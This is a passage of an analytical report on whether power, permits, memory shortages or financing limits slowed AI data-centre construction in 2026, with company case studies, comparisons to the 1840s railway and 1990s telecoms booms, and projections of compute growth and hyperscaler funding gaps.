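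Nscale, a British neocloud, planned to install 23,040 Nvidia GPUs at Loughton by early 2027. *Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Microsoft ended its agreement with Nscale for the site in October, after grid officials told Nscale that they could not supply enough power until the 2030s. Nscale is now looking for other sources of power. At Fortune's prices, the GPUs would cost between $600 million and $900 million. While chips are scarce, another buyer would probably take them, so the site may go unused for some years while the GPUs are used elsewhere.

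The evidence for a physical cause is strong in New Jersey and Loughton, where officials controlled the permits and the grid connection. It is weaker in Texas, because a picture of a building without generators can't show whether the supplier was late or IREN ordered late to save cash. IREN's own explanation of the earlier delay supports the view that the supplier was late.

Microsoft itself had no shortage of money. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) reports that its cash flow was well above forecasts in the same results, and bond buyers ordered more than four times the amount it offered that week. Microsoft may still be holding back somewhat. EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026) reports that it is reviewing projects with IREN, Nebius and Nscale, dropping some it considers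 risky, and debating whether to sign new contracts of this kind. If Microsoft is worried about these companies' debts as well as their schedules, weak credit will have lost them a customer.

### Oracle and Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter in New Mexico is central to Oracle's $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI with computing capacity. In September 2026 Oracle sent the developer, a Blue Owl subsidiary, a force majeure notice. Such a notice invokes a clause that relieves a company of some duties when events beyond its control interfere. Oracle cited possible delays in getting power, according to Reuters' *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026).

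Reuters' source said that Oracle can't end the lease under any circumstances, even with the notice, but can pay the lower construction-stage rent for longer if the site doesn't open in 2028 as planned. Oracle also remains responsible for the cost of the project's debt. Blue Owl has about $3 billion of equity in the project, on which it earns 9% a year during construction and expects about 11% afterwards. A year's delay would therefore postpone roughly $60 million of Blue Owl's income.

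A lack of money is an unlikely cause here, because about 20 banks had already lent $18 billion for the project in 2025. *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* (Peck, 2026) reports that the state land commissioner rejected part of the plans in the summer of 2026, which forced delays. ServerNews also reported problems with the gas supply.

The delay did make Oracle's projects less attractive to lenders. On 18 September, before news of the notice, banks were privately quoting Jupiter's loans at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to 钛媒体's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压*. If such a loan pays 7% and is due in three years, an investor can earn about 11% a year by buying it at 90 cents, and so has little reason to lend to a similar new project at 7%.

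When news of the notice about one site's permit problem came out, credit spreads also jumped on bonds for several other data centres with Oracle as the tenant. This briefly raised borrowing costs for those sites, though the spreads partly recovered by the evening.

Some investors in Oracle's own bonds may have welcomed the notice. Johnathan Owen, a portfolio manager at TwentyFour Asset Management, told Peck that a company wouldn't want to pay rent on a project that doesn't exist yet. But if tenants can delay rent when power is late, future lenders to such projects have reason to ask for more protection or a higher rate.

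### Blue Owl and the Michigan site

The campus in Saline Township is the best evidence that a hyperscaler's project can have trouble getting financing. Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Related Digital announced it in October 2025. Blue Owl had been the main backer of Oracle's largest American sites, but in December it decided not to fund this one. *Oracle data center plan hit as Blue Owl walks* (Business Recorder, 2025) cites a source who said that Blue Owl considered the leases less favourable than those in its earlier Oracle deals. *Funding stalls for Oracle’s Michigan datacenter as Blue Owl bows out* (Wang, 2025) cites a Financial Times report that lenders had asked for stricter lease and debt terms, partly because of Oracle's growing debt.

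Oracle, however, said that Related Digital had picked the best equity partner from several candidates and that the talks were "on schedule", according to Bloomberg's *Oracle Says Blue Owl Not in Michigan Deal, Talks on Track* (2025). Michigan Public's *Developers dispute that financing for Michigan data center project is "in limbo"* (2025) reports that one of the companies involved also denied that the project had financing problems.

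Later events fit the Financial Times' account better. Related Digital (2026) announced the financing only on 24 April. *Oracle data centre US$16 bil financing gets over the line* (Barbuscia, Mutua and Wong) describes "months of stop-and-start negotiations" before then. Bank of America sold $14 billion of bonds, of which Pimco bought about $10 billion, and Blackstone put in about $2 billion of equity. The bonds pay 7.5% and run until 2045, according to Paul Hastings (2026), a law firm that worked on the sale.

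Six months earlier, the financing vehicle for Meta's Hyperion campus had borrowed at 6.58%. On $14 billion, the difference in rates adds about $130 million a year, less than 2% of the roughly $7.7 billion that a gigawatt costs each year. Oracle's weaker credit probably explains part of the difference, and market changes between the two debt sales may explain another part.

Lenders may also have wanted to limit how much they lent against Oracle's rent, much as bond managers limit their holdings of one company. Barbuscia and colleagues note that banks had already assembled $38 billion for its sites in Texas and Wisconsin, in addition to the $18 billion in New Mexico. A bank or fund that held a large part of that $56 billion had reason to ask for better terms on the next deal.

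The dispute probably delayed the project very little. *Related Digital secures financing for $16 billion Oracle data center in Michigan* (Arámburo, 2026) reports that work began in February 2026. That was about two months after Blue Owl dropped out and two months before the bond sale, so other money funded the first stage. Construction might have started a little sooner if Blue Owl had stayed, but the main effect of investors' caution was a higher interest rate.

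### Neoclouds and smaller developers

Firmus, an Australian neocloud backed by Nvidia, dropped a $5 billion share sale in October 2026. The company blamed volatile markets and said the terms didn't reflect its strength. *Australian Nvidia-backed AI data centre operator Firmus scraps $5 billion IPO* (Murdoch and Chen, 2026) reports that demand was lukewarm at a valuation of $30.6 billion, almost three times its early August valuation of $10.5 billion.

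Investors may have been willing to fund Firmus at a lower price. Their $5 billion would have bought about 16% of the company at the $30.6 billion valuation, if that figure includes the new money, and almost a third at August's valuation plus the new money. Firmus might have been able to sell shares at a price between those two valuations, but it looked for private money instead. Its refusal to sell at a lower price fits Myers and Majluf's model.

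Firmus has two sites running and five in early development, one of them on the Indonesian island of Batam. It must make up to $550 million of advance payments for Batam's chips by December, according to *Neoclouds Stack* (2026), from the small newsletter Second Order by TKN. If Firmus missed those payments, an immediate sale of the chips to another customer would suggest that chips were scarce, whereas a failure to find anyone else who could afford them would suggest that money was the constraint.

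Lenders may have come closer to refusing outright in the case of TensorWave, which runs only AMD's chips. It has signed a $6.5 billion lease, which relies on AMD's credit, on a Texas campus developed by Fermi. Second Order by TKN reports that the hall still had no funding for construction on 30 October. If that is right, a chip maker's support is not always enough to bring in lenders, which weakens Epoch AI's argument that suppliers can use their own credit to get customers' projects built.

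Nebius did borrow $3.5 billion from Citi, but only for 364 days and at a margin that rises every 90 days. It took this bridge loan, meant to be replaced with longer-term debt, while investors in high-yield bonds waited for the American midterm elections. Chips take about five years to earn back their cost, so Nebius can't repay the loan from their rent in one year. It will have to borrow again, sell shares or find cash elsewhere in 2027, whatever the market is like then.

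Lenders' caution has some basis. In the quarter to August 2026, the small neocloud ChronoScale billed customers $41.5 million for services that cost it $45.6 million to provide. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* describes a week in which investors worried about young neoclouds' debts and other risks.

These cases support the prediction that weak builders run short of money first. They are much weaker evidence that the whole industry is slowing, because another company can use the chips that Firmus and TensorWave don't buy, as long as it has somewhere to put them.

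### Reasons to blame suppliers

Managers have an incentive to blame suppliers for delays, because shareholders like to hear that customers want more than a company can deliver. If managers admitted that lenders wanted a higher rate, the shares might fall and the next loan might cost more.

Contracts can create the same incentive. A force majeure clause generally covers only events beyond a company's control, so Oracle would have had to cite power or permits even if its main aim was to postpone rent. Reuters' source said securing the power was Oracle's responsibility, so it is doubtful that the clause applies.

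However, Oracle has been just as ready to deny physical problems. In December 2025 it rejected a report that shortages of labour and materials were delaying its data centres for OpenAI, a week before the news about Blue Owl. In September 2026 it said Project Jupiter remained on schedule on the day its force majeure notice became public. Its usual response has been to deny any delay. Microsoft's statement deserves somewhat more weight because the company admitted a problem and the satellite images are broadly consistent with the statement.

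The financiers have an interest in how these events are explained. Blue Owl would rather appear to have rejected a bad deal than to have lost a competitive one, and a bond manager who wants higher yields may exaggerate the risks. The most reliable evidence comes from people with little stake in the explanation, such as the grid officials in England and the land commissioner in New Mexico. On this evidence, problems with power and permits delayed more capacity than a lack of money did.

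### Shortages across the industry

The International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook, published in November 2026, names slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as the main limits on data-centre growth. It found that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can now support, and it expects not all of them to be completed (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026).

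A long queue for grid connections can exaggerate demand, because a developer may apply in several places but intend to build only one data centre. These extra applications also delay companies with serious plans. Power equipment, such as transformers and switchgear, can delay a site even after the grid operator has approved it. At WhiteFiber, another neocloud, work to bring switchgear into service interrupted billing for the first 20 megawatts of one site in early November, according to Second Order by TKN.

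Chip packaging joins a processor to stacks of fast memory on a shared base. A shortage of packaging or memory limits the number of finished AI chips, even when factories can make enough processors.

Memory is the clearest test, because AI companies compete for it with makers of phones and computers. The market researcher IDC estimated in December that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity. It expected the average price of a smartphone to rise about 29% in 2026, and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall about 14%, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026).

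IDC expects phone and PC shipments to fall again in 2027, which suggests that memory is still scarce. If AI builders had run short of money in the autumn, they would probably have cancelled orders, freeing memory for phone makers. The forecast is therefore good evidence that AI companies had plenty of money when they placed their orders. It is weaker evidence about their finances in December, because buyers with firm contracts keep taking deliveries for some time after money runs short.

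Figures on construction are harder to interpret, because an unstarted site could lack a grid connection, a lender or a customer. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that by mid-2026, builders had started only half of the sites due to open by the end of the year. ServerNews reports that 30% to 50% of the capacity planned for 2026 may slip to 2027 or later.

There is little sign that customer demand was weak. Azure's revenue grew 48% over the year to September, according to 金融界, and Microsoft said that demand still exceeded supply. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years, though this forecast depends partly on how much capacity it adds.

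Smaller providers have also sold far more capacity than they can yet supply. Nscale has contracts worth $103.4 billion, most of them for data halls that are not running. Crusoe, which develops sites around their power supply, has contracted more than 6 gigawatts but has only about 1 gigawatt running. These backlogs are better evidence that demand is unmet than of why it is unmet, because a young company may have signed contracts it can't finance.

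### How scarcity uses up money

Shortages also make finance a tighter limit, because they raise the cost of each unit of compute. Suppose Quarry, the invented cloud company, has $38 billion for a one-gigawatt site, with $26 billion for computing equipment and $12 billion for everything else. Higher memory and chip prices then raise the equipment cost by a quarter, to $32.5 billion. The site now costs $44.5 billion, so $38 billion pays for only 0.85 gigawatts. Quarry can still build the full gigawatt if it can borrow another $6.5 billion. If its credit rating prevents that, money limits its construction, even though a memory shortage caused the problem. Memory remains the limit for the industry as a whole, because giving every builder more money would mostly raise prices.

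Higher prices also make spending a poor measure of construction. According to Fitzgerald, the four larger hyperscalers' capex in the third quarter of 2026 was 84% higher than a year earlier. If equipment and building prices had risen by 20% on average, that capex would have bought only about 53% more equipment and building than a year earlier.

Delay is also expensive, because a gigawatt site full of chips costs about $7.7 billion a year at a 7% cost of capital, whether or not it has power. Without the chips, the building and its equipment cost about $1.3 billion a year. A builder that expects power to arrive late therefore has good reason to postpone buying chips, which lowers its capex even though it can still borrow.

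For weaker companies, power delays can also cut off funding. Lambda, a neocloud, has loans that pay out only as each hall switches on, according to Second Order by TKN. Nscale gets paid only after it delivers working computers. One missing grid connection can leave a company like this without loan money or revenue, and its accounts will look much like those of a company that lenders have stopped funding.

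Share prices also fell after a report linked IREN to Microsoft's AI spending delay. IREN lost 9%, Nebius 11% and CoreWeave 7% on the same day (Moadel, *IREN Sinks 9% After Report Links It to Microsoft's AI Spending Delay*, 2026). IREN has also moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualised revenue into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). Its AI cloud business earned $200 million in the latest quarter, or $800 million annualised, about a fifth of the target. A lower share price makes it more expensive for IREN to cover the gap by selling shares.

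Oracle's site in Port Washington, Wisconsin, shows how weak credit can in turn lead to a power problem. The campus needs a new transmission line. In August 2026 the state's Public Service Commission withdrew its earlier finding that the application was complete, so the approval process has to start again (Tomich, 2026, *Wisconsin tells $1.4B data center power line to start over*). *Regulators Force Do-Over For $1.7 Billion Data Center Power Line Plan* (Schulz, 2026) reports that the commission thought the plan kept changing. The difference between the two articles' cost figures, $1.4 billion and $1.7 billion, suggests that it was still changing. Aterio thinks the site may miss its planned opening in the second half of 2027 (ServerNews, 2026, *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети*).

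More money would not have got the line approved. But Wisconsin also sets credit-rating requirements for large data-centre operators, which Oracle is challenging, according to Wisconsin Watch's *We Energies says Oracle dispute won't derail Port Washington data center* (2026). Oracle's credit has also been downgraded, according to Kaeding's *WEC CEO Says Oracle Will Meet Tough Data Center Finance Rules* (2026). Oracle has to provide collateral to get electricity. Scott Lauber, who runs We Energies' parent company, doesn't expect this to be a long-term problem, according to WisBusiness' *WEC Energy Group CEO confident Oracle will meet collateral requirements* (2026). Still, any cash or borrowing capacity Oracle pledges to the utility can't be spent on chips, and a company with Microsoft's credit rating would presumably have to pledge much less.

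## Earlier investment booms in railways and telecoms

Investors' doubts about AI have so far stopped a few weak builders and made others pay more for financing. In two earlier booms, British railways in the 1840s and American telecoms in the late 1990s, construction fell by more than half within a few years of investors losing confidence. The two industries raised money very differently, which helps explain why the telecoms companies slowed sooner.

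### Railway shares paid by instalment

A British railway company needed an act of Parliament before it could force landowners to sell. Its promoters first signed up subscribers, who paid a deposit, typically 5% or 10% of each share's price. Once Parliament approved the line, the directors collected the rest in instalments, known as calls, as construction went on. A subscriber who missed a call could lose the shares or face a lawsuit.

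Buying shares in instalments let people promise far more money than they had. For example, a shopkeeper could sign up for 20 shares at £50 each by paying a deposit of £5 per share, or £100 in total. If the partly paid shares soon traded at £10, the shopkeeper could sell them and double the money. A shopkeeper who kept the shares owed another £900 over the next few years.

The British Parliament authorised 805 miles of railway in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846 (Odlyzko, 2010, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*). Railway spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, when the national government's whole budget was about £50 million. Almost all the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. Companies could also borrow, but generally no more than a third of their share capital, so debt could supply up to about a quarter of their total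 funding.

Campbell (2010), in *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'*, compiled a weekly share index of the established railways. The index rose 72% between January 1843 and August 1845, fell 18.5% by the end of November, steadied in 1846 and declined again from January 1847. Construction kept growing for well over a year after the first fall because subscribers had already promised the money.

In 1847, railway companies needed subscribers to pay instalments on their shares to fund the busiest year of construction, but money was scarce. After poor harvests, Britain paid for imported grain partly in gold, and the Bank of England's interest rate reached 8% in October as a financial crisis hit banks and merchants. Subscribers who couldn't pay an instalment from their savings had to sell other shares, which lowered prices further. Companies postponed work and dismissed labourers. The construction workforce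 fell from more than 250,000 in 1847, about twice the size of the British Army, to about 100,000 in 1849.

New lines also had to compete with existing ones for investors. Campbell finds that the dividend yield on established railways rose from 3.3% in February 1844 to 7.3% in October 1848. An investor who could earn 7.3% from a working railway had little reason to pay for an unbuilt line that might earn less. The yield was higher partly because investors expected dividends to fall, and they did, from 7.2% of the shares' face value in July 1847 to 2.9% at the end of 1850.

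The shortage of money affected new plans much more than lines already under construction. Parliament authorised only 8 miles of new line in 1850, and companies never built about a third of the mileage it had approved during the boom. Yet companies spent more in 1850 than in any year before 1845. According to Odlyzko, they had put so much into half-built lines that finishing them for a small return seemed better than abandoning them.

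Contemporaries disagreed about whether money was the main problem. In 1845, The Times and James Wilson, the founder of The Economist, warned that calls on shareholders would strain the money market, and the later fall in share prices seemed to prove them right. Odlyzko argues that a more fundamental problem was too little traffic to pay for so many lines. Campbell disputes Odlyzko's view that investors were irrational, because the prices of established railways were consistent with their dividends, growth and risk, though this is weaker evidence about new lines, which the share index leaves out. But Campbell also finds that the larger network reduced returns even though receipts kept growing. The crisis of 1847 therefore probably hastened a decline that poor returns would have caused anyway.

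### Telecoms built with borrowed money

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American telephone markets to new companies just as internet use was starting to grow rapidly. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) date the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. They attribute both to changes in technology and regulation, which made forecasts highly uncertain and, as it turned out, highly inaccurate. Capital spending by listed telecoms companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000.

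Established telephone companies could pay for much of this from customers' bills. New carriers had to build networks before they had many customers, so they relied heavily on high-yield bonds, which pay more because the borrower's rating is below investment grade. Some of these bonds paid no cash interest for the first five years. This let a carrier build without much revenue, but it needed customers or new lenders by the time payments began.

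Equipment makers also lent to their customers. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a start-up that connected office buildings by radio. Winstar used the loans to buy equipment, and Lucent could report sales it had financed itself. In April 2001 Lucent refused to lend more and Winstar filed for bankruptcy, so Lucent lost a customer and much of the money it had lent. Chip makers that now guarantee their customers' debts face a similar risk.

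Carriers also badly overestimated demand. Many people in the industry repeated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was actually doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the first rate but only eightfold at the second. New equipment also let each glass fibre carry many colours of light at once, which greatly increased the capacity of cables already in the ground.

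Rivals often built along the same routes. Gerena, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, describes companies in Washington laying fibre beside cables that others had buried a month earlier. The mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on new trenches. Traffic was still growing, but capacity had grown so much faster that by 2002 carriers were using less than 3% of their fibre.

Technology shares peaked in March 2000. Telecoms spending was falling within about a year, and by 2003 it had dropped by more than half. A railway company could sue investors for money they had promised, but a new carrier depended on selling another bond or receiving the next instalment of a supplier's loan. The carrier could also stop ordering equipment much more easily than a railway could abandon an unfinished tunnel.

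A lack of money can't explain all the cuts. In May 2001, when the industry was already cutting back, WorldCom, a large carrier with an investment-grade rating, sold $11.8 billion of bonds, then a record for an American company. SBC, a profitable local telephone company, reduced its yearly capex from about $13 billion in 2000 to about $5 billion in 2003. It could still borrow cheaply, so weak demand is a more likely reason than a lack of financing. WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002 after admitting accounting fraud, which shows that a successful bond sale can be poor evidence of a company's health.

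Many of the networks remained in use after the companies that owned them failed. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* calls the bust a catastrophe for business investment and employment but notes that the fibre is still in use. The original investors in some of the assets recovered almost nothing. Iridium spent around $6 billion on a satellite telephone network before private investors bought it out of bankruptcy for $25 million, according to Caslon.

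### AI investment on the same scale

The simplest way to compare the booms is to divide companies' annual spending by their home country's GDP. Odlyzko equated British railway investment in 1847 with more than $1 trillion in the American economy of around 2010, or about 7% of GDP. Slok (2026) reports in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* that telecoms spending peaked at 1.2% of GDP in 2000. That figure matches the $121 billion that listed companies spent that year.

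In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) expects the five hyperscalers to spend more than $800 billion in 2026. If American GDP is about $32 trillion, $800 billion is 2.5% of it. Matching the railways' 7% would require about $2.2 trillion a year.

| | British railways, 1840s | US telecoms, 1996–2002 | AI, five hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest yearly investment, share of GDP | About 7% (1847) | 1.2% (2000) | About 2.5% (2026), possibly not the peak |
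| Part funded by debt | Up to about a quarter | High at new carriers, lower at established ones | New debt equal to 32% of capex in the year to mid-2026 |
| First market stress | August 1845, shares peak | March 2000, technology shares peak | August 2026, a large concession on Alphabet's bonds |
| Time until construction fell | About two years | About a year | No fall known by early December 2026 |
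| What became of the assets | Most lines begun were finished, at low returns | New owners bought networks cheaply and used the fibre later | Chips last a few years, buildings and power connections much longer |

The 2.5% overstates AI investment inside the United States. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) notes that some hyperscaler capex is unrelated to AI and that the companies operate worldwide, although the figure also leaves out private AI companies. Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of the spending is in the United States, which would reduce the share to about 1.8%. Goldman's estimate of American AI investment in 2026 is also 1.8% of GDP, according to AskFuzz. By either measure, AI investment is larger than telecoms investment was at its peak and much smaller than British railway investment.

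AI investment looks larger when averaged over a whole boom. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that American AI investment will average 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. 许 reports in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%* that the comparable averages are 2.2% for American railways between 1870 and 1890 and about 1.1% for the internet and fibre boom. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft of the same paper gave averages of 2.8% for AI, 2.4% for the railways and 0.8% for telecoms, using slightly different years for the railways. In six months, the AI average thus went from about a sixth above the railway average to almost two-thirds above it, mostly because the projection for AI rose.

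The AI average is a forecast, while the others describe completed booms. It assumes that builders complete 183 gigawatts of capacity in the United States by 2032 and keep investing in projects that open later. If they spent only half as much, the average would be about 1.8%, below that of the American railways.

AI investment is also growing unusually fast. Slok expects hyperscaler capex to rise from 1.4% of GDP in 2025 to about 3% in 2027, or roughly 0.85 percentage points a year. During the telecoms boom, the share rose by about 0.15 points a year, according to 鲍 in *Apollo首席经济学家：AI烧钱速度创历史之最*. Slok warns that AI investment could also fall quickly if demand disappoints. That is plausible, but the speed of any fall would depend partly on how much money and equipment the companies had already committed, as it did for the railways.

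### The Federal Reserve's comparison

The Federal Reserve found in its November 2026 financial stability report that the pace of data-centre investment may soon exceed that of the telecoms boom, according to 第一财经. The estimate uses companies' cash spending on capex, 财联社 reports. By Slok's figures, hyperscaler capex had already passed the telecoms peak in 2025, so the Federal Reserve probably counts different companies or compares the booms at the same stage.

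The Federal Reserve also found that hyperscalers' strong cash flows had reduced their need to borrow for investment on this scale, at least until 2026. This differs from both earlier booms. A credit squeeze in 1997, for example, would have stopped many new telecoms carriers almost at once.

The hyperscalers' advantage shrank in 2026 as capex overtook operating cash flow. The Federal Reserve estimated that investors held more than $1.1 trillion of public debt tied to advanced computing by October, according to Lichtenberg. Private loans add to that total, but their amount is hard to measure. A Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis paper on ten large technology companies found that data-centre builders were relying more on debt while chip makers still funded their own expansion, according to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026). Lucent, by contrast,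 needed $6.5 billion of bank credit in early 2001, just as its customers were failing. Today's chip makers are therefore better able than Lucent was to keep supporting weak customers for a while.

### Strong builders and short-lived chips

Neoclouds most closely resemble the new telecoms carriers because their debt is expensive and they rely on suppliers' help. Hyperscalers, which have large existing businesses and good credit, are more like SBC. SBC's cuts suggest that such companies could keep building through a credit squeeze but would still slow down if customers stopped wanting more capacity.

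Customers now want more computing than hyperscalers can supply, whereas most fibre was unused in 2002. A credit squeeze could reduce that demand too, because some customers pay partly with investors' money.

Chips also lose value much faster than track or fibre. Suppose a gigawatt site costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion is for computing equipment that lasts five years and $12 billion is for everything else, which lasts twenty. If demand collapses and the site stands empty for three years, the accounting value of the equipment falls to $10.4 billion and that of the rest to $10.2 billion. The total is 54% of the original cost, compared with 88% for a fibre network with a 25-year life after the same period. Market prices could fall much further in both cases, as Iridium's did.

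After a crash, the buildings and their power connections would probably be the most useful assets left. A new owner could buy them cheaply and install newer chips, much as later internet companies used fibre that bankrupt carriers had laid. But the new owner would still have to pay about two-thirds of the cost of a complete site.

Surplus capacity would also disappear sooner because chips are short-lived. If companies built too much and then stopped, much of the excess equipment would wear out or become uncompetitive within several years, whereas unused fibre could be left in the ground for decades and used later. But short chip lives also mean that companies must keep spending to maintain the same amount of computing. Replacing a fifth of the equipment at a one-gigawatt site each year costs $5.2 billion. A long financing squeeze could therefore reduce the amount of computing in service as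 well as slow its growth, though owners could delay the reduction by running old chips for longer.

### Booms that ended differently

Other railway booms are a reason not to generalise from two crashes. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes a British railway mania in the 1830s that was also huge and highly speculative but made money for investors. The initial enthusiasm collapsed, but a few years later the collapse seemed premature because projects started during the boom had succeeded. A loss of confidence can thus stop worthwhile as well as wasteful construction. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) reports that British companies added about as much track in the 1860s as in the 1840s, helped by opaque accounting and new financial methods.

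The railway boom of the 1840s and the telecoms boom that ended in 2000 are famous because they ended in crashes, so they are little help in estimating how likely an AI crash is. Construction took one year to fall in one case and two in the other, but two cases are too few to predict when AI data-centre construction would fall. The railway boom does show that companies can keep building for more than a year after investors first take fright, if they have already secured the money. Continued construction at the end of 2026 is therefore weak evidence that hyperscalers will be able to finance the sites they plan to start in 2027 as easily as those already under way.

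## Forecasts of spending and compute growth

Sites that start in 2027 and later need new money. How much computing it buys follows from a simple identity:

new compute = spending on chips × compute per dollar

Growth in the computing power sold is the product of growth in spending and growth in performance per dollar. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance as it did a year earlier. This implies that spending grew by a factor of about 2.5 / 1.49 = 1.68, or 68% a year. That is close to the 70% trend in the five hyperscalers' capex, although Epoch AI derived one from chip sales and the other from SEC filings.

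New compute and compute per dollar have both grown unevenly. New compute grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chip first sold in large numbers. Epoch AI finds some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Compute per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI puts the average yearly gain in compute per dollar between 36% and 66%, with 90% confidence.

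A company that is short of money can get more computing performance per dollar by changing supplier. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e provided about two and a half times as much peak performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. The comparison favours Google because it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which excludes the profit an outside buyer would have to cover.

The data on compute per dollar also end before most of the recent rise in memory prices. *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), by the market researcher TrendForce, reports that contract prices for server memory rose 64% in the second half of 2025. TrendForce expected a further rise of about 270% in 2026. If memory made up a quarter of an AI server's cost and then tripled in price, the server would cost 50% more, which would cancel a normal year's improvement in compute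 per dollar.

### Compute growth on a flat budget

If spending on chips stopped growing, each year's purchases would still add 1.49 times as much compute as the previous year's. Total compute in use would grow faster than that at first, because recent purchases are large compared with all earlier ones.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chip makers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. The total tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of these were sold that year. The table compares two budgets, assuming that sales in 2026 were 2.5 times those in 2025. It does not account for the retirement of old chips.

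| Total AI compute sold, million H100 equivalents | Spending keeps growing 68% a year | Spending stays at its 2026 level |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 53 | 53 |
| End of 2027 | 136 | 103 |
| End of 2028 | 344 | 177 |
| End of 2029 | 864 | 287 |

With a flat budget, total compute still almost doubles in 2027 and grows more than fivefold in three years, but it ends at only a third of the level it would reach on trend. If spending fell by a third each year, each year's new chips would still add as much compute as the previous year's. A financing squeeze that only stopped budgets from growing would therefore slow compute growth a great deal without halting it.

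The two factors also affect each other. If hyperscalers stopped raising their budgets, memory would probably become cheaper, so each dollar would buy more compute. But chip makers with fewer orders might take longer to develop the next generation of chips.

If total spending stopped growing, the leading AI developers might not be affected for some time, because they could keep growing by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year. If two developers with a combined 20% share continued at that rate while total spending stayed flat, they would use about 40% of the world's compute after one year and nearly all of it after two.

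After that, their growth would depend on total production. To quadruple compute every year at the present rate of chip improvement, the industry would have to multiply its spending by about 2.7 every year. Epoch AI thinks growth on that scale would be feasible only if AI began to accelerate the whole economy.

### The funding gap at different growth rates

Suppose the five hyperscalers' capex and operating cash flow are equal at $700 billion a year, roughly the position in the autumn of 2026. If capex then grows 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%, as in Epoch AI's trends, the yearly gap after n years is

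gap = 700 × (1.70^n − 1.23^n)

The next table shows this gap and the gaps at other growth rates. A negative figure is a surplus. The last column assumes that chip spending grows as fast as capex.

| Capex growth | Cash-flow growth | Gap after 1 year, $ billion | After 2 years | After 3 years | Yearly growth of new compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 23% | 330 | 960 | 2,140 | 2.5 times |
| 70% | 40% | 210 | 650 | 1,520 | 2.5 times |
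| 40% | 23% | 120 | 310 | 620 | 2.1 times |
| 40% | 30% | 70 | 190 | 380 | 2.1 times |
| 20% | 23% | −20 | −50 | −90 | 1.8 times |
| 0% | 23% | −160 | −360 | −600 | 1.5 times |

American companies sold $1.9 trillion of bonds from January to August 2026, 29.8% more than a year earlier, according to Brill. At that pace they would sell about $2.9 trillion in a full year. The first-year gap of $330 billion is about 12% of that annual total, and the bond market could probably absorb it at somewhat higher yields. The second-year gap is a third of the total, and the third-year gap is three-quarters. These shares understate the difficulty because many companies sell new bonds only to repay old ones, while hyperscalers would be asking investors for additional money.

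The first row is also hard to believe beyond the second year because capex would reach $3.4 trillion in the third, about a tenth of America's present GDP. A shortage of money, equipment or customers would slow the growth before then.

Slower capex growth narrows the gap much more than faster cash-flow growth does. Raising cash-flow growth from 23% to 40% reduces the third-year gap by less than a third. Lowering capex growth from 70% to 40% reduces it by more than two-thirds, but also reduces new compute in the third year by 44%.

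The difference is also large relative to the companies' debt capacity. This calculation uses the earlier assumptions of $400 billion of net debt and $800 billion of EBITDA, with EBITDA growing 23% a year. If capex grew 40% and the five companies borrowed to cover the whole gap, they would stay just below the lower downgrade threshold for three years. If capex grew 70%, they would pass the lower threshold in the second year and the upper one in the third. Dividends and lease payments would bring both dates forward, and issuing new shares would delay them.

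In the latest quarter, the two growth rates were even further apart. *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动 继续看好网安、国产GPU及SaaS* (中金在线, 2026) reports that, by a Chinese broker's count, the four larger companies' cash capex rose 108% from a year earlier, while their operating cash flow rose only 10.4%. If capex and operating cash flow both started at $700 billion, a full year of growth at those rates would leave capex about $680 billion higher. Alphabet's fine and growing parts inventory reduced cash flow that quarter, so the figures probably exaggerate the problem, but they show that 23% is not a safe minimum.

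### Published projections for 2027 and after

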